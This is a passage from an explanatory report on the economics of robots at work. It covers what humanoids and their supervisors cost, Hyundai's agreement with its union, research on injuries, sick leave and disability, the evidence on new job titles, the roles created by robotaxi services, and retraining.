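| Robot is free | $15.00 |
| Robot works at full human speed | $15.00 |
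| One supervisor for each robot | $75.00 |

Speed matters most because it affects the whole cost, while the robot's price affects only half of it. Doubling the speed saves as much as getting the robot for free. Only finished work counts toward speed, so if a fifth of the attempts fail, half speed becomes 40% and the cost rises to $37.50.

Failures also take up the supervisor's time. Suppose each robot makes 60 attempts an hour and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure. With a 1% failure rate, four robots together need about five minutes of help an hour. With a 25% failure rate, they need two hours of help every hour, more than one supervisor can give. If every robot needs its own supervisor, even a free robot working at full human speed is no cheaper than a worker. Intervention rates therefore matter greatly to the cost of using humanoids, but figures from their makers are missing.

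*Models Matter* (2026) estimates that an actual robot arm costs about $40,000, plus $20,000 for setup. The paper's electricity figures imply a lifetime of 20,000 hours, so the arm costs about $3 an hour. But in 24 hours, it would do only about 75% of what a person does in an eight-hour shift, which is a quarter of human speed. An hour's worth of human work would therefore cost about $12, or $42 with the hypothetical supervisor.

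The hypothetical robot is also an extreme case of so-so automation. Four robots, each working at half a person's speed, do the work of two people and need one supervisor, so one of the two jobs disappears and the employer saves nothing.

### Hyundai's robots and its union

The carmaker Hyundai, which owns most of Boston Dynamics, plans to use about 25,000 of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoids in Hyundai and Kia factories over the next few years, according to Lee (2026) in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*. Hyundai's robot training centre in Georgia began pilot operations in June 2026. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that in November, Atlas was on its way to a semiconductor factory for its first real-world tests there.

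In June 2026, long before any humanoid could take its members' jobs, the union at Hyundai in South Korea prepared to use a possible strike to win job protections against the Atlas robot (Lee, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, 2026). Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, thinks the union already expected the robots to come and wanted a deal to limit the harm to workers. Hyundai replied that the dispute was about pay and working conditions, and that the first Atlas robots would start work in 2028, only at its American plant (Darth Sahara, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, 2026).

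Hyundai and its union reached a tentative deal in August after 60 hours of strikes, including the first full-day walkout in ten years. Hyundai agreed to share information on new projects and to raise the retirement age from 60 to 65 if the law changes (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*, 2026). It also agreed to hire 500 factory workers over two years (권 and 황, *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 2026). In return, the union accepted that robotics is essential to the company's survival (Prokerala, *Hyundai Motor, labour union tentatively reach wage agreement*, 2026). Dockworkers on the American east coast, by contrast, won a ban on full automation.

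The 500 new posts keep factory work open to beginners for at least two years. A higher retirement age could leave them fewer vacancies, because older workers would stay longer. If Hyundai later needs fewer people, it may cut hiring first, as German manufacturers with robots seem to have done.

### Forecasts from banks and consultants

The British bank Barclays forecasts that the market for humanoids could reach $200 billion by 2035. It also estimates that robots could by then fill up to 60% of the gap that ageing leaves in China's workforce. China accounted for 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025, so such a change is most likely to start there.

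Barclays expects humanoids to reshape work rather than reduce it, noting that more than 60% of employment in 2018 was in roles that did not exist in 1940. This shows that economies create new kinds of work over several decades, but it is little help in predicting whether a cleaner who loses a job to a humanoid would get one of the new ones.

The consulting firm Bain expects humanoids to take on "a meaningful share of physical jobs" within three to five years, including in construction, cleaning and food preparation, but it advises most companies that it is too soon to spend heavily on them. Trials so far give little support to Bain's timetable, though learned control is improving quickly and could make the trial results out of date.

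## Injury, sick-leave and disability records

Robots can affect workers' health as well as their jobs and pay. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* describes robots that weld, lift heavy car parts and drill in deep mines. Workers who no longer do these tasks avoid the injuries they can cause. But those who stay may have to keep up with the machines and repeat the same few movements all day, which strains muscles and joints. Technicians are also at risk when they go inside the fences that keep everyone else away from the robots. People who lose their job, or fear losing it, may become ill even if they never work near a robot.

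### Amazon: fewer severe injuries, more strains

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries (defined as those that made the worker miss days of work) but 77% more non-severe ones.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* gives broken bones and bad falls as examples of severe injuries. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often lead to lighter duties. The researchers also read thousands of workers' online posts. Workers at robotic sites described the work as "not physically exhausting", but some reported having to pick two to three times as many items as those at traditional sites.

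Burtch and colleagues found that around Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale, sprains and strains rose more at robotic sites than at traditional ones, relative to injuries such as cuts and fractures. The faster pace of work is a likely cause, because orders surge at these times while a site's robots stay much the same. Temporary staff could also explain part of the difference if robotic sites take on more of them at peak times.

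The news organisation Reveal obtained Amazon's records for 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injuries were more common at warehouses with robots, according to the Wired article *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, which the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, reposted. Amazon told Reveal that robotics was making jobs safer.

Much of this conflict probably comes from different definitions of "serious". Reveal counted injuries that led to days off or job restrictions, according to a Verge report copied on the website Techyes. A strained wrist that moves a worker to lighter duties therefore counts as serious in Reveal's figures but as non-severe in the academic study. A hypothetical warehouse shows how both findings can be right.

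| Invented warehouse, injuries per 100 workers a year | Without robots | With robots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker misses days of work | 4 | 2.4 | −40% |
| Worker stays but moves to lighter duties | 4 | 7.1 | +77% |
| Serious injuries by Reveal's definition | 8 | 9.5 | +19% |

With these percentage changes, the total rises at any site that starts with more than about half as many non-severe injuries as severe ones. The example assumes that every non-severe injury leads to a change of duties, which is nearly true of Amazon's recorded injuries in New York State. In 2022, 95% of them forced the worker to change duties or take time off, according to the *Fighting for Safe Work Data Brief* (2023) from NELP, an American workers' rights group.

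Severe injuries can also fall without work becoming safer. If a robotic site has more light work to offer, an injured worker may move to another station instead of going home, and the same injury then counts as non-severe. This reclassification could explain the whole pattern only if traditional sites had nearly twice as many severe injuries as non-severe ones.

The Washington Post found that serious injuries were about twice as likely at Amazon's warehouses as at other companies' in 2020. This is a reason to worry about how Amazon runs its warehouses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of robots, because the Amazon figure combines robotic and traditional sites.

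### Regions with more robots

Most research on factory robots finds that injuries fall. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, used American injury records from 2005 to 2011, collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year. The records express injuries as a rate:

injury rate = injuries / total hours worked × 200,000

The injury rate is the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers, who together work about 200,000 hours a year. In areas with 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers, the rate was lower by about 1.2 injuries, and in manufacturing it was lower by 1.75. Gihleb and colleagues estimate that the robots added over the period saved $1.69 billion a year in injury costs.

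The effect looks too large to come from robots alone. A fall of 1.2 per 100 is 12 per 1,000, or about nine injuries a year for each additional robot. The sampled employers are larger firms in dangerous industries and probably have more robots than the local average, so the real number per robot should be lower. The period also includes the recession, when car plants cut overtime and hired few beginners. Both changes could have reduced injuries on their own.

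South Korean evidence also links robots to fewer injuries. The economist Hyejin Kim studied the country's workers' compensation claims from 2010 to 2019. Regions with about ten more robots per 1,000 workers had 8% fewer injuries per 100 workers, and 16.9% fewer that caused permanent disability, according to The Korea Times' *Robots can reduce workplace injuries by 8%* (2023). People who install, repair and inspect the robots still face risk, The Asia Business Daily reports in *As Industrial Robot Adoption Increases... Industrial Accidents Decrease, Health Conditions Improve*. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) cites an Italian study by Filomena and Principe that found fewer fatal and non-fatal accidents, particularly among men in physically demanding jobs.

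Findings on general health are less consistent. Gunadi and Ryu found that a 10% increase in robots per 1,000 American workers was associated with about 10% fewer low-skilled people reporting poor health. If that relationship held over larger changes, doubling the number of robots would roughly halve the number of people in this group who report poor health, which is hard to believe.

Liu and colleagues estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers in China lowers the probability of chronic disease by 8.67%, according to Healthcare Economist's *Robots and Health* (2025). But *Industrial robots and worker health in China* (2026) links robots to more chronic disease and worse mental health among manufacturing workers, and finds mixed results for everyone else. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because a city's average health could improve while its factory workers' health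 gets worse.

### When the people at risk have left

A factory's injury rate covers only people who still work there. Suppose a factory has 40 welders, with ten injuries per 100 workers a year, and 60 other workers, with two. Robots then replace 30 of the welders.

| Invented factory | Injuries a year | Workers | Injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 5.2 | 100 | 5.2 |
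| After, with the remaining jobs unchanged | 2.2 | 70 | 3.1 |
| After, with other jobs 50% more dangerous | 2.8 | 70 | 4.0 |

The factory's injury rate falls by 40% even though none of the remaining jobs has become safer. It still falls by almost a quarter if those jobs become much more dangerous. The factory has prevented some injuries, because nobody gets burned doing the welding that robots now do. But if a welder leaves and then hurts his back on a building site or becomes depressed at home, the factory's records don't include it.

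The rate can also change because of who leaves. If workers with bad backs leave first, those who remain are healthier on average, regardless of how the robots affect workers' health.

Gihleb and colleagues' German study avoids much of this problem because it followed the same people over time. It based each person's exposure to robots on the occupation they trained for, which doesn't change when someone loses a job. A typical increase in exposure (one standard deviation) lowered the likelihood of reporting a disability by 5% and of having a physically demanding job by 4%. These modest effects are better evidence that robots can protect health than the large fall in American injury rates.

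### Norway: more sick leave among those who stay

Umblijs and Østbakken (2025), in *Sick of Robots*, linked Norwegian firms' robot imports to doctor-certified sick leave between 2003 and 2018. They followed people who stayed at the same firm from three years before its first robot to four years after, and compared them with workers at firms that bought their first robot at least five years later. Sick leave in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the robots arrived.

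The table shows how many more days of sick leave a year people took after the robots arrived. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Norwegian workers | All sick leave | Muscle and joint problems | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +1.7* | +0.8* | +0.2* |
| Manual workers | +2.7* | +1.5* | +0.2 |
| Manual workers with routine tasks | +4.8* | +2.4* | +0.4 |
| Engineers and technicians | +1.2* | +0.4 | +0.3* |
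| Office workers | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Routine workers took almost a week more sick leave a year, half of it for muscle and joint problems. Few of them work directly with the robots, but they may have to handle the robots' output at a faster pace. Umblijs and Østbakken also found that the share of manual workers fell at firms with robots, which may have left each remaining manual worker with more to do.

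They report a rise in injuries only among engineers and technicians, especially those who maintain machines. The estimate for routine workers is higher but less precise, so the table is weak evidence that technicians are at greater risk. The finding is consistent, though, with the Korean warning about repair and installation.

These results are compatible with fewer accidents elsewhere. A sore shoulder that develops over months may never enter an accident log, but a doctor can certify sick leave for it. Norwegian employees also get full pay for up to a year of sick leave, so they can afford to stay home with pain that an American might work through.

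The increase was about 2.7 days at firms that bought their first robot before 2009 and 1.3 days at those that bought their first one later. Newer robots may be easier to work with, or employers may have learned to organise the work better.

In Norway, average sick leave across all of a firm's employees, including those who joined or left, rose by about 2.5 days. People who had previously been on sick leave were less likely to leave the firm after the robots arrived. This change in who stayed made robots look worse for health. The departure of the least healthy workers would have the opposite effect.

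### Disability benefits

Altindag and colleagues studied applications to Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), the American programme for people who worked and paid into it before becoming disabled. They compared 557 commuting zones between 2004 and 2016, using European robot adoption as the instrumental variable, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done for employment.

One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered annual disability applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents, or roughly 0.75%. Applications fell by about 13 per 100,000 people aged 55 to 64, and that group's employment rate rose by 0.28 percentage points. Robots may have kept older workers healthier, or the exposed areas may have had more jobs for people with health problems. The study can't separate these explanations.

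The average zone added 2.32 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies about 35,000 fewer applications a year across the sample. Each application costs the government an expected $97,600 in future disability and health benefits, based on earlier research on people who applied because of the recession. Multiplying the two gives a saving of $3.4 billion a year, or about $17,000 a year for each robot added. With the margin of error, the total ranges from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion, even if the cost per application is right. The $3.4 billion is the present value of benefits the government would have paid over many years, not a cut in one year's spending.

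The timing is a reason for caution. Altindag and colleagues found that from 2004 to 2013, applications did not fall in exposed areas and may have risen slightly. The clear fall from the 2004 level appears only in periods ending in 2015 or later, after the car industry had recovered, and the estimates depend mostly on car making. Adjusting for local changes in car employment barely altered the result, but a recovering car plant also creates jobs at shops and other local businesses, which this adjustment may not capture.

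Displacement by robots can push people onto disability benefits. *Robots and Non-Participation* (Di Giacomo and Lerch, 2026) estimates that each additional American robot between 1993 and 2014 drove four people out of the labour force. An earlier version, *The Effects of Industrial Robots on U.S. Local Labor Markets* (Lerch, 2023), estimates that about 39% of those who left retired early, 10.5% received disability benefits and 8% went to college, while most of the others lived on savings or a relative's income. Together, these estimates imply that every ten robots moved about 16 people into early retirement and four onto disability benefits. The shares come from comparing regions, since Lerch could not follow individuals.

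Both studies can be right. Di Giacomo and Lerch cover more of the years in which robots reduced employment, and they look at people who left the labour force. Altindag and colleagues count applications from everyone, so a larger fall among people who kept their jobs can hide a small rise among displaced workers. If so, their $3.4 billion figure is a poor guide to how robots affect public budgets when they displace many people, because it leaves out lost taxes and the cost of early retirement.

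### Mental health and deaths

The evidence of psychological harm is strongest in the United States. Gihleb and colleagues found that 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers increased deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5% and the number of days on which people reported poor mental health by 14.9%. They found no significant effect on suicide. They also found no significant effect on mental health in Germany, which they attribute to the fact that service jobs grew and robots displaced few workers there.

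Lerch also finds that job loss affects health more than working near robots does. In areas with more robots, physical and mental health got worse among people without a job, but not among those who had one. Hospital admissions for severe mental disorders and substance abuse rose too. Many Americans lose their health insurance along with their job, and Lerch finds signs that people went without treatment because of the cost. Going without treatment can turn a manageable illness into a disability.

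The figures for deaths are less certain than those for workplace injuries. Gihleb and colleagues studied a period that includes the collapse in car sales, but Venkataramani and O'Brien found a rise in overdose deaths between 1993 and 2007, before the recession, so the recession can't be the whole explanation. A separate study by Venkataramani and colleagues linked car assembly plant closures to opioid deaths. Plants can close for many reasons, so some deaths in car towns that these studies attribute to robots may be due to closures that would have happened without robots.

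## New roles: evidence from job titles, interviews and surveys

Losing a job seems to harm health more than working near robots does, so it matters a great deal whether displaced workers find other work. Some of that work may be new in kind, and the task model calls its creation the reinstatement effect. Headcounts rarely show this effect, because a robot technician and a packer each count as one employee. Researchers have instead looked for new work in lists of job titles, and some have interviewed people who run the machines. The American economy keeps producing new kinds of jobs, but few of the recent ones are in driving or factory work.

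### New titles in the census

The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their job in their own words. Its staff look up each answer in an index of about 35,000 job titles, grouped into several hundred occupations. If staff keep seeing an answer that fits no existing title, managers decide whether to add it. For example, the index gained "automatic welding machine operator" by 1940 and "technician, wind turbine" by 2010.

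In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index up to 2018 to find the titles each one added. They excluded rewordings such as "software applications developer", because the index already had "software developer". A new title can describe work that people already did. Restaurants had sommeliers long before 2010, but too few for the Bureau to list them separately.

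The Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues estimated this from the number of titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they assume 5% of its workers do new work. By this method, about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including factory and office jobs. After 1980, new work became scarcer in construction, transport, production and clerical jobs. College graduates found it in the professions instead, while people without a college education found it mostly in low-paid personal and health services.

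### Counting the people directly

The same four researchers later gained access to the confidential job descriptions of about 18 million workers, collected between 2011 and 2023. For *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), they matched each description to the closest title in the index and found that 18.3% of workers had a title added since 1970. The older method gave 32.8%.

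| Share of workers with a title added since 1970 | Estimated from the number of titles | Counted directly |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 33% | 18% |
| Transport | 25% | 7% |
| Production | 29% | 15% |
| Construction | 39% | 16% |
| Cleaning and protective services | 24% | 13% |
| Farming and mining | 24% | 7% |
| Technicians | 39% | 39% |
| Health services | 43% | 54% |

The older method assumes that a new title attracts its full share of workers at once, which is unlikely. The direct count may be slightly too low, because the researchers accepted only fairly close matches with new titles. But the gap is very large for most physical work. In transport, 93% of workers still have a kind of job that was in the index by 1970.

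This casts some doubt on the 60% as well. If it were too high by the same proportion, the true share would be about 33%. The error is probably smaller, because workers have had decades to move into jobs with titles from the 1940s and 1950s.

### Smaller figures from shorter periods

Lin (2009), in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, introduced the method of estimating new work from the number of job titles, but his figures are much lower. In 1980, 8.5% of American workers did work that was missing from the 1965 list. The share was 8.2% in 1990, compared with the 1977 list, and 4.4% in 2000, compared with the 1990 list.

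Most of the difference arises because Lin's comparisons cover 10 to 15 years, while the 60% figure covers 78 years. His figures amount to roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points a year, which would add up to between 35% and 50% over 78 years. The fall to 4.4% is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Lin used a government dictionary of occupations for the first two comparisons and the census index for the third.

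Estimates of new work also depend on the rules for deciding which job titles are new. For titles added in the 1990s, Lin's figure is 4.4%, compared with 11.4% in the data behind *New Frontiers*, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). Both figures come from the census index. Such counts can therefore show that new work is common, but they can't measure its pace precisely.

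### Inventions that replace work and inventions that extend it

Autor and colleagues also wanted to know which inventions lead to new titles. They compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's list of tasks and its list of job titles. They treat the titles as a description of what the occupation produces. A patent counts as automation if it resembles the tasks and as augmentation if it resembles the titles. Augmentation means that the invention makes the occupation's output better, more varied or more useful. A patent can count as both.

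The researchers compared texts that use different words by turning each text into a set of coordinates, with related meanings close together. They kept the closest 15% of patent-occupation pairs. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automation for mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for beauty workers.

Occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained new job titles about 1.8% faster over a decade. Automation patents did not predict new titles once the researchers controlled for augmentation. Employment grew in occupations with more augmentation and shrank in those with more automation. The researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier as an instrumental variable and concluded that the inventions caused these changes.

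New work tends to appear outside the occupations that lose tasks. From 1980 to 2018, machinists and cabinetmakers had a lot of automation compared with augmentation, and the reverse was true for industrial engineers. A machine that takes over a machinist's tasks may create new tasks for an engineer, but the machinist benefits only if he can become an engineer.

The method has weaknesses. A patent that resembles an occupation's tasks may describe a machine that nobody bought. The two measures are also strongly correlated (0.74 after 1980, where 1 would be a perfect match), so the results depend heavily on the occupations where the measures differ.

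### What job titles can't show about robots

None of these counts isolates jobs created by robots. In the 2026 study, Autor and colleagues used a language model to judge which new job titles were related to technology. About 80% of the production workers with new titles held one of these, but the category covers every kind of technology, so the number who have their jobs because of robots is unknown.

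Titles can also stay the same while the work changes. A welder who now programs welding robots may still write "welder" on the form. The Bureau doesn't systematically remove obsolete titles, so the index can't show which jobs have disappeared. Its latest edition dates from 2018, before most of today's robotaxi jobs existed.

### Why losses can appear before new jobs

New jobs may also come later than the losses. Esposito and Zhang explain the delay by comparing established firms with new ones. An established firm already has a product and customers, so it can use a better machine to save labour almost immediately. A new firm has to develop and test a product and find buyers before it needs many employees. Its founders may work unpaid for months, during which payroll statistics don't count them.

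Their historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost nearly a million. This contrast is partly true by definition, because a firm can't shrink in the year it is founded. Stronger evidence is that firms founded in 1978 or later provided 42% of payroll jobs by 1998, and each year's new firms together still had about 80% of their initial jobs after five years.

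Esposito and Zhang also compared 84 industries by their exposure to automation patents. The table shows how employment differed in industries whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, as a percentage of each industry's total employment in 1978. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Industries more exposed to automation | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that already existed in 1976 | −5.0 (1.8) | −9.4 (6.6) |
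| Firms founded later | +0.8 (1.3) | +5.9 (7.2) |

The early loss is well supported, but the later gain is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. Even if both figures for 1998 are right, after 20 years new firms had replaced only about 63% of the jobs lost at older ones.

The paper's model of AI gives more hopeful results. If AI suddenly becomes 50% more efficient, paid hours fall by 4.6% at once and recover in about three years. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours dip by only 0.2% and recover by about the seventh year. If statistics recorded new work one to three years late, the dip would look three to four times as deep, and the recovery could seem to take almost 12 years. If people have a stronger preference for leisure as they get richer, paid hours are still about 0.5% lower after 15 years.

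Both authors work at micro1, which supplies people to train AI models and so benefits from the idea that AI creates jobs. Their model was also not built for robots. Robots take longer to install than software, which would spread out the job losses, but new firms that do physical work also need premises and equipment before they can hire. The pooled studies of robots also show little sign of a later recovery.

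### Where a taxi driver's tasks went

Interviews and observation can show new roles before they appear on any official list. In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) studied robotaxi services using interviews, observation, documents and government data on occupations. They found that removing the driver reorganises the whole service. Companies spread some of the driver's tasks over several roles, merge others into one, and add new roles to support the machine.

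An earlier study by the same researchers, *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023), shows where each task went. Kaplan and her colleagues took 11 robotaxi rides in 2022 and interviewed 13 experts, most of them on American services. For human-driven services, they relied on two detailed studies by other researchers.

| Task | Ride-hail car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
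| Cleaning and refuelling | Driver | Service technician |
| Helping passengers in the car | Driver | Nobody |
| Answering questions | Driver and app | Remote assistant and app |
| Dealing with accidents and other incidents | Driver | Field support agent |
| Watching the car from a distance | Nobody | Remote assistant |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |

One person used to do most of this work, and now three kinds of worker share what is left of it. The table doesn't show how many people work in each role. A driver drives one car, while a remote assistant can help many. Two of the study's three researchers later estimated that robotaxis need 57% to 76% fewer frontline workers for the same rides, which would mean the work has shrunk, although the study's title suggests it has only moved.

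Some of the new roles may not last. One interviewee described plans for cars that drive themselves through the car wash and to the charger, which would replace part of the service technician's job. Some companies still employed dispatchers to spread cars around the city, but Kaplan and colleagues expect that role to shrink as services become established. Passengers will also need less help from remote assistants once they are used to the cars. Repair work seems more likely to last, because robotaxis need both ordinary mechanical work and sensor maintenance.

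The clearest loss without a driver is help for passengers, such as folding a wheelchair or walking a frail passenger to the door. Designers can add ramps, but disabilities vary so much that a vehicle that suits everyone could be prohibitively expensive. But some women preferred a driverless car because a driver had assaulted them.

In *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs* (Burleigh, 2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, argues that robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs, since they need technicians and operators. But the largest of the Waymo depots that Lyft runs in Nashville has only about 70 full-time jobs, Landymore reports, and Lyft planned to fill half the posts at a new depot with former drivers. If that depot also employs 70 people, 35 of them would be former drivers.

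Two former drivers there said they preferred the new work, one because of its regular hours, though the other missed talking to passengers. Lyft chose whom the reporters could interview, so the drivers' satisfaction may not be typical.

### What firms and workers report

*Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers to the US Annual Business Survey, which covered firms' use of technology between 2016 and 2018. Only about 2% of firms used robots, but large firms were much more likely to, so a larger share of workers had robots at their workplace. Firms that had adopted robots or other advanced technologies mostly said they now needed more skilled people. They reported little or no clear effect on their total number of employees.

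This matches the records of firms that adopted robots, which also leave out the jobs lost at competitors. The answers don't show whether firms trained their own workers for the skilled jobs or hired other people.

Suzanne Berger and Benjamin Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) interviewed managers at American manufacturers for *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022) and found few robots at the smaller plants. Smaller plants often make many products in small batches, and an experienced machinist can switch between products far more easily than a programmed robot can. Easier programming could remove much of this obstacle, so the managers' answers may not apply to the robots now being tested.

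In 2024, Armstrong and other MIT researchers surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries for *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*. More of them expected robots and AI to improve their safety, pay and autonomy at work than expected the opposite. Those who solved complex problems at work or felt valued by their employer were especially positive. In an experiment within the survey, the prospect of a financial reward improved people's views of automation, but the prospect of a say in how their employer used it made no significant difference.

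A survey of workers leaves out people who have lost their job and given up looking for another. It also measures expectations, and someone who has never worked next to a robot can easily be too optimistic or too pessimistic about it.

### Who gets the new work

Esposito and Zhang estimate that, across the whole economy, jobs in titles added between 1990 and 2018 numbered about 1.09 times the jobs lost in shrinking occupations. They count an occupation as shrinking if it grew more slowly than total employment. If only absolute losses count, the ratio is 2.92. Both ratios use the older method of estimating new work, which gave almost twice the directly counted number for titles added since 1970. Correcting for an error of the same size here would lower the 1.09 to about 0.6.

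When robots displace workers, the technical jobs created nearby replace only a fraction of those lost. Amazon's Shreveport warehouse gained roughly one technician for every four jobs removed, and Suncor expected to add one position for every five drivers it no longer needed. Any other new jobs have to come from elsewhere, perhaps another employer or industry.

Autor and colleagues found that people with an advanced degree were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than people with only a high-school diploma, even in the same occupation, industry and county. The self-employed were 3 percentage points less likely to be in new work than employees, which is discouraging for ride-hail drivers. People in cities were slightly more likely to be in new work.

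The evidence on age is less clear. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of the research, describes people under 30 as the most likely to do new work. This is true within the same occupation, where people aged 55 to 64 were about 0.8 points less likely to do it, but across all occupations the older group was very slightly more likely. Older workers already in the right occupation can evidently move into new work, but those who have to change occupation may find it harder.

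New work pays about 1.8% more than existing work for similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium is 3.8% for job titles linked to technology and 1.0% for the rest. It is largest for recent technology titles, at more than 9%, and has almost disappeared for those from the 1970s, probably because more people have learned the skills. These figures compare people within an occupation, so they don't show what a lorry driver would earn after becoming a care assistant.

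For workers without a four-year degree, production and clerical jobs provided more than 40% of new work in the 1940s but less than 25% in 2011–2023. Health and personal services now provide a larger share. A displaced factory worker is therefore more likely to find new kinds of work in a care home than in another factory, usually at lower pay.

Factories can create new roles for local people when demand is strong enough. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large plants in some counties. By 1950, the share of workers in new job titles was 0.35 percentage points higher there than in similar counties, and 0.61 points higher within manufacturing. There was no such difference in 1940. People who lived in these counties before the war were also more likely to move into new work.

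The American telephone company AT&T introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940, and the number of local operators fell by 50% to 80% within a decade of each change. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) that young women who entered the labour market later were just as likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew. But the new jobs mostly went to people other than the former operators, who were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

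### Does retraining work?

Retraining is the usual proposal for closing this gap, but the results for displaced workers are mixed. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (2005) studied displaced workers who went to community college. A year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Technical, maths and science courses raised them by about 14% for men and 29% for women, while other courses added little or nothing. But people who sign up for maths may differ from those who don't, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

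*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) makes a better comparison, between similar workers who were accepted and rejected by a US programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The programme combines retraining with longer unemployment benefits. Some of the officials who decide on applications are more lenient than others, so similar workers can get different decisions. Those who were accepted earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, but by the end of that time their annual earnings were no higher than those of the workers who had been turned down.

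Kenneth Fortson and colleagues (2017) got more disappointing results from a randomised trial of the main federal job-training programmes. Access to money for training had not raised people's earnings after 30 months, though that may be too early to judge, since people earn less while they study.

Training may work better before people start their careers. Autor and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Salomons and others, which found that workers do better when their vocational courses include new skills, especially in occupations that technology is changing. Updating these courses helps future mechanics more than drivers who left school 30 years ago.

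None of these studies followed people whose work a robot had taken over, or tested whether they could move into jobs looking after robots. Some robotaxi companies have set up mechanics' courses with community colleges, and Amazon runs a mechatronics apprenticeship. If such a course has more applicants than places, the company could choose among them by lottery, as one Japanese prefecture did with its robot subsidies, and compare what the accepted and rejected applicants earn five years later.
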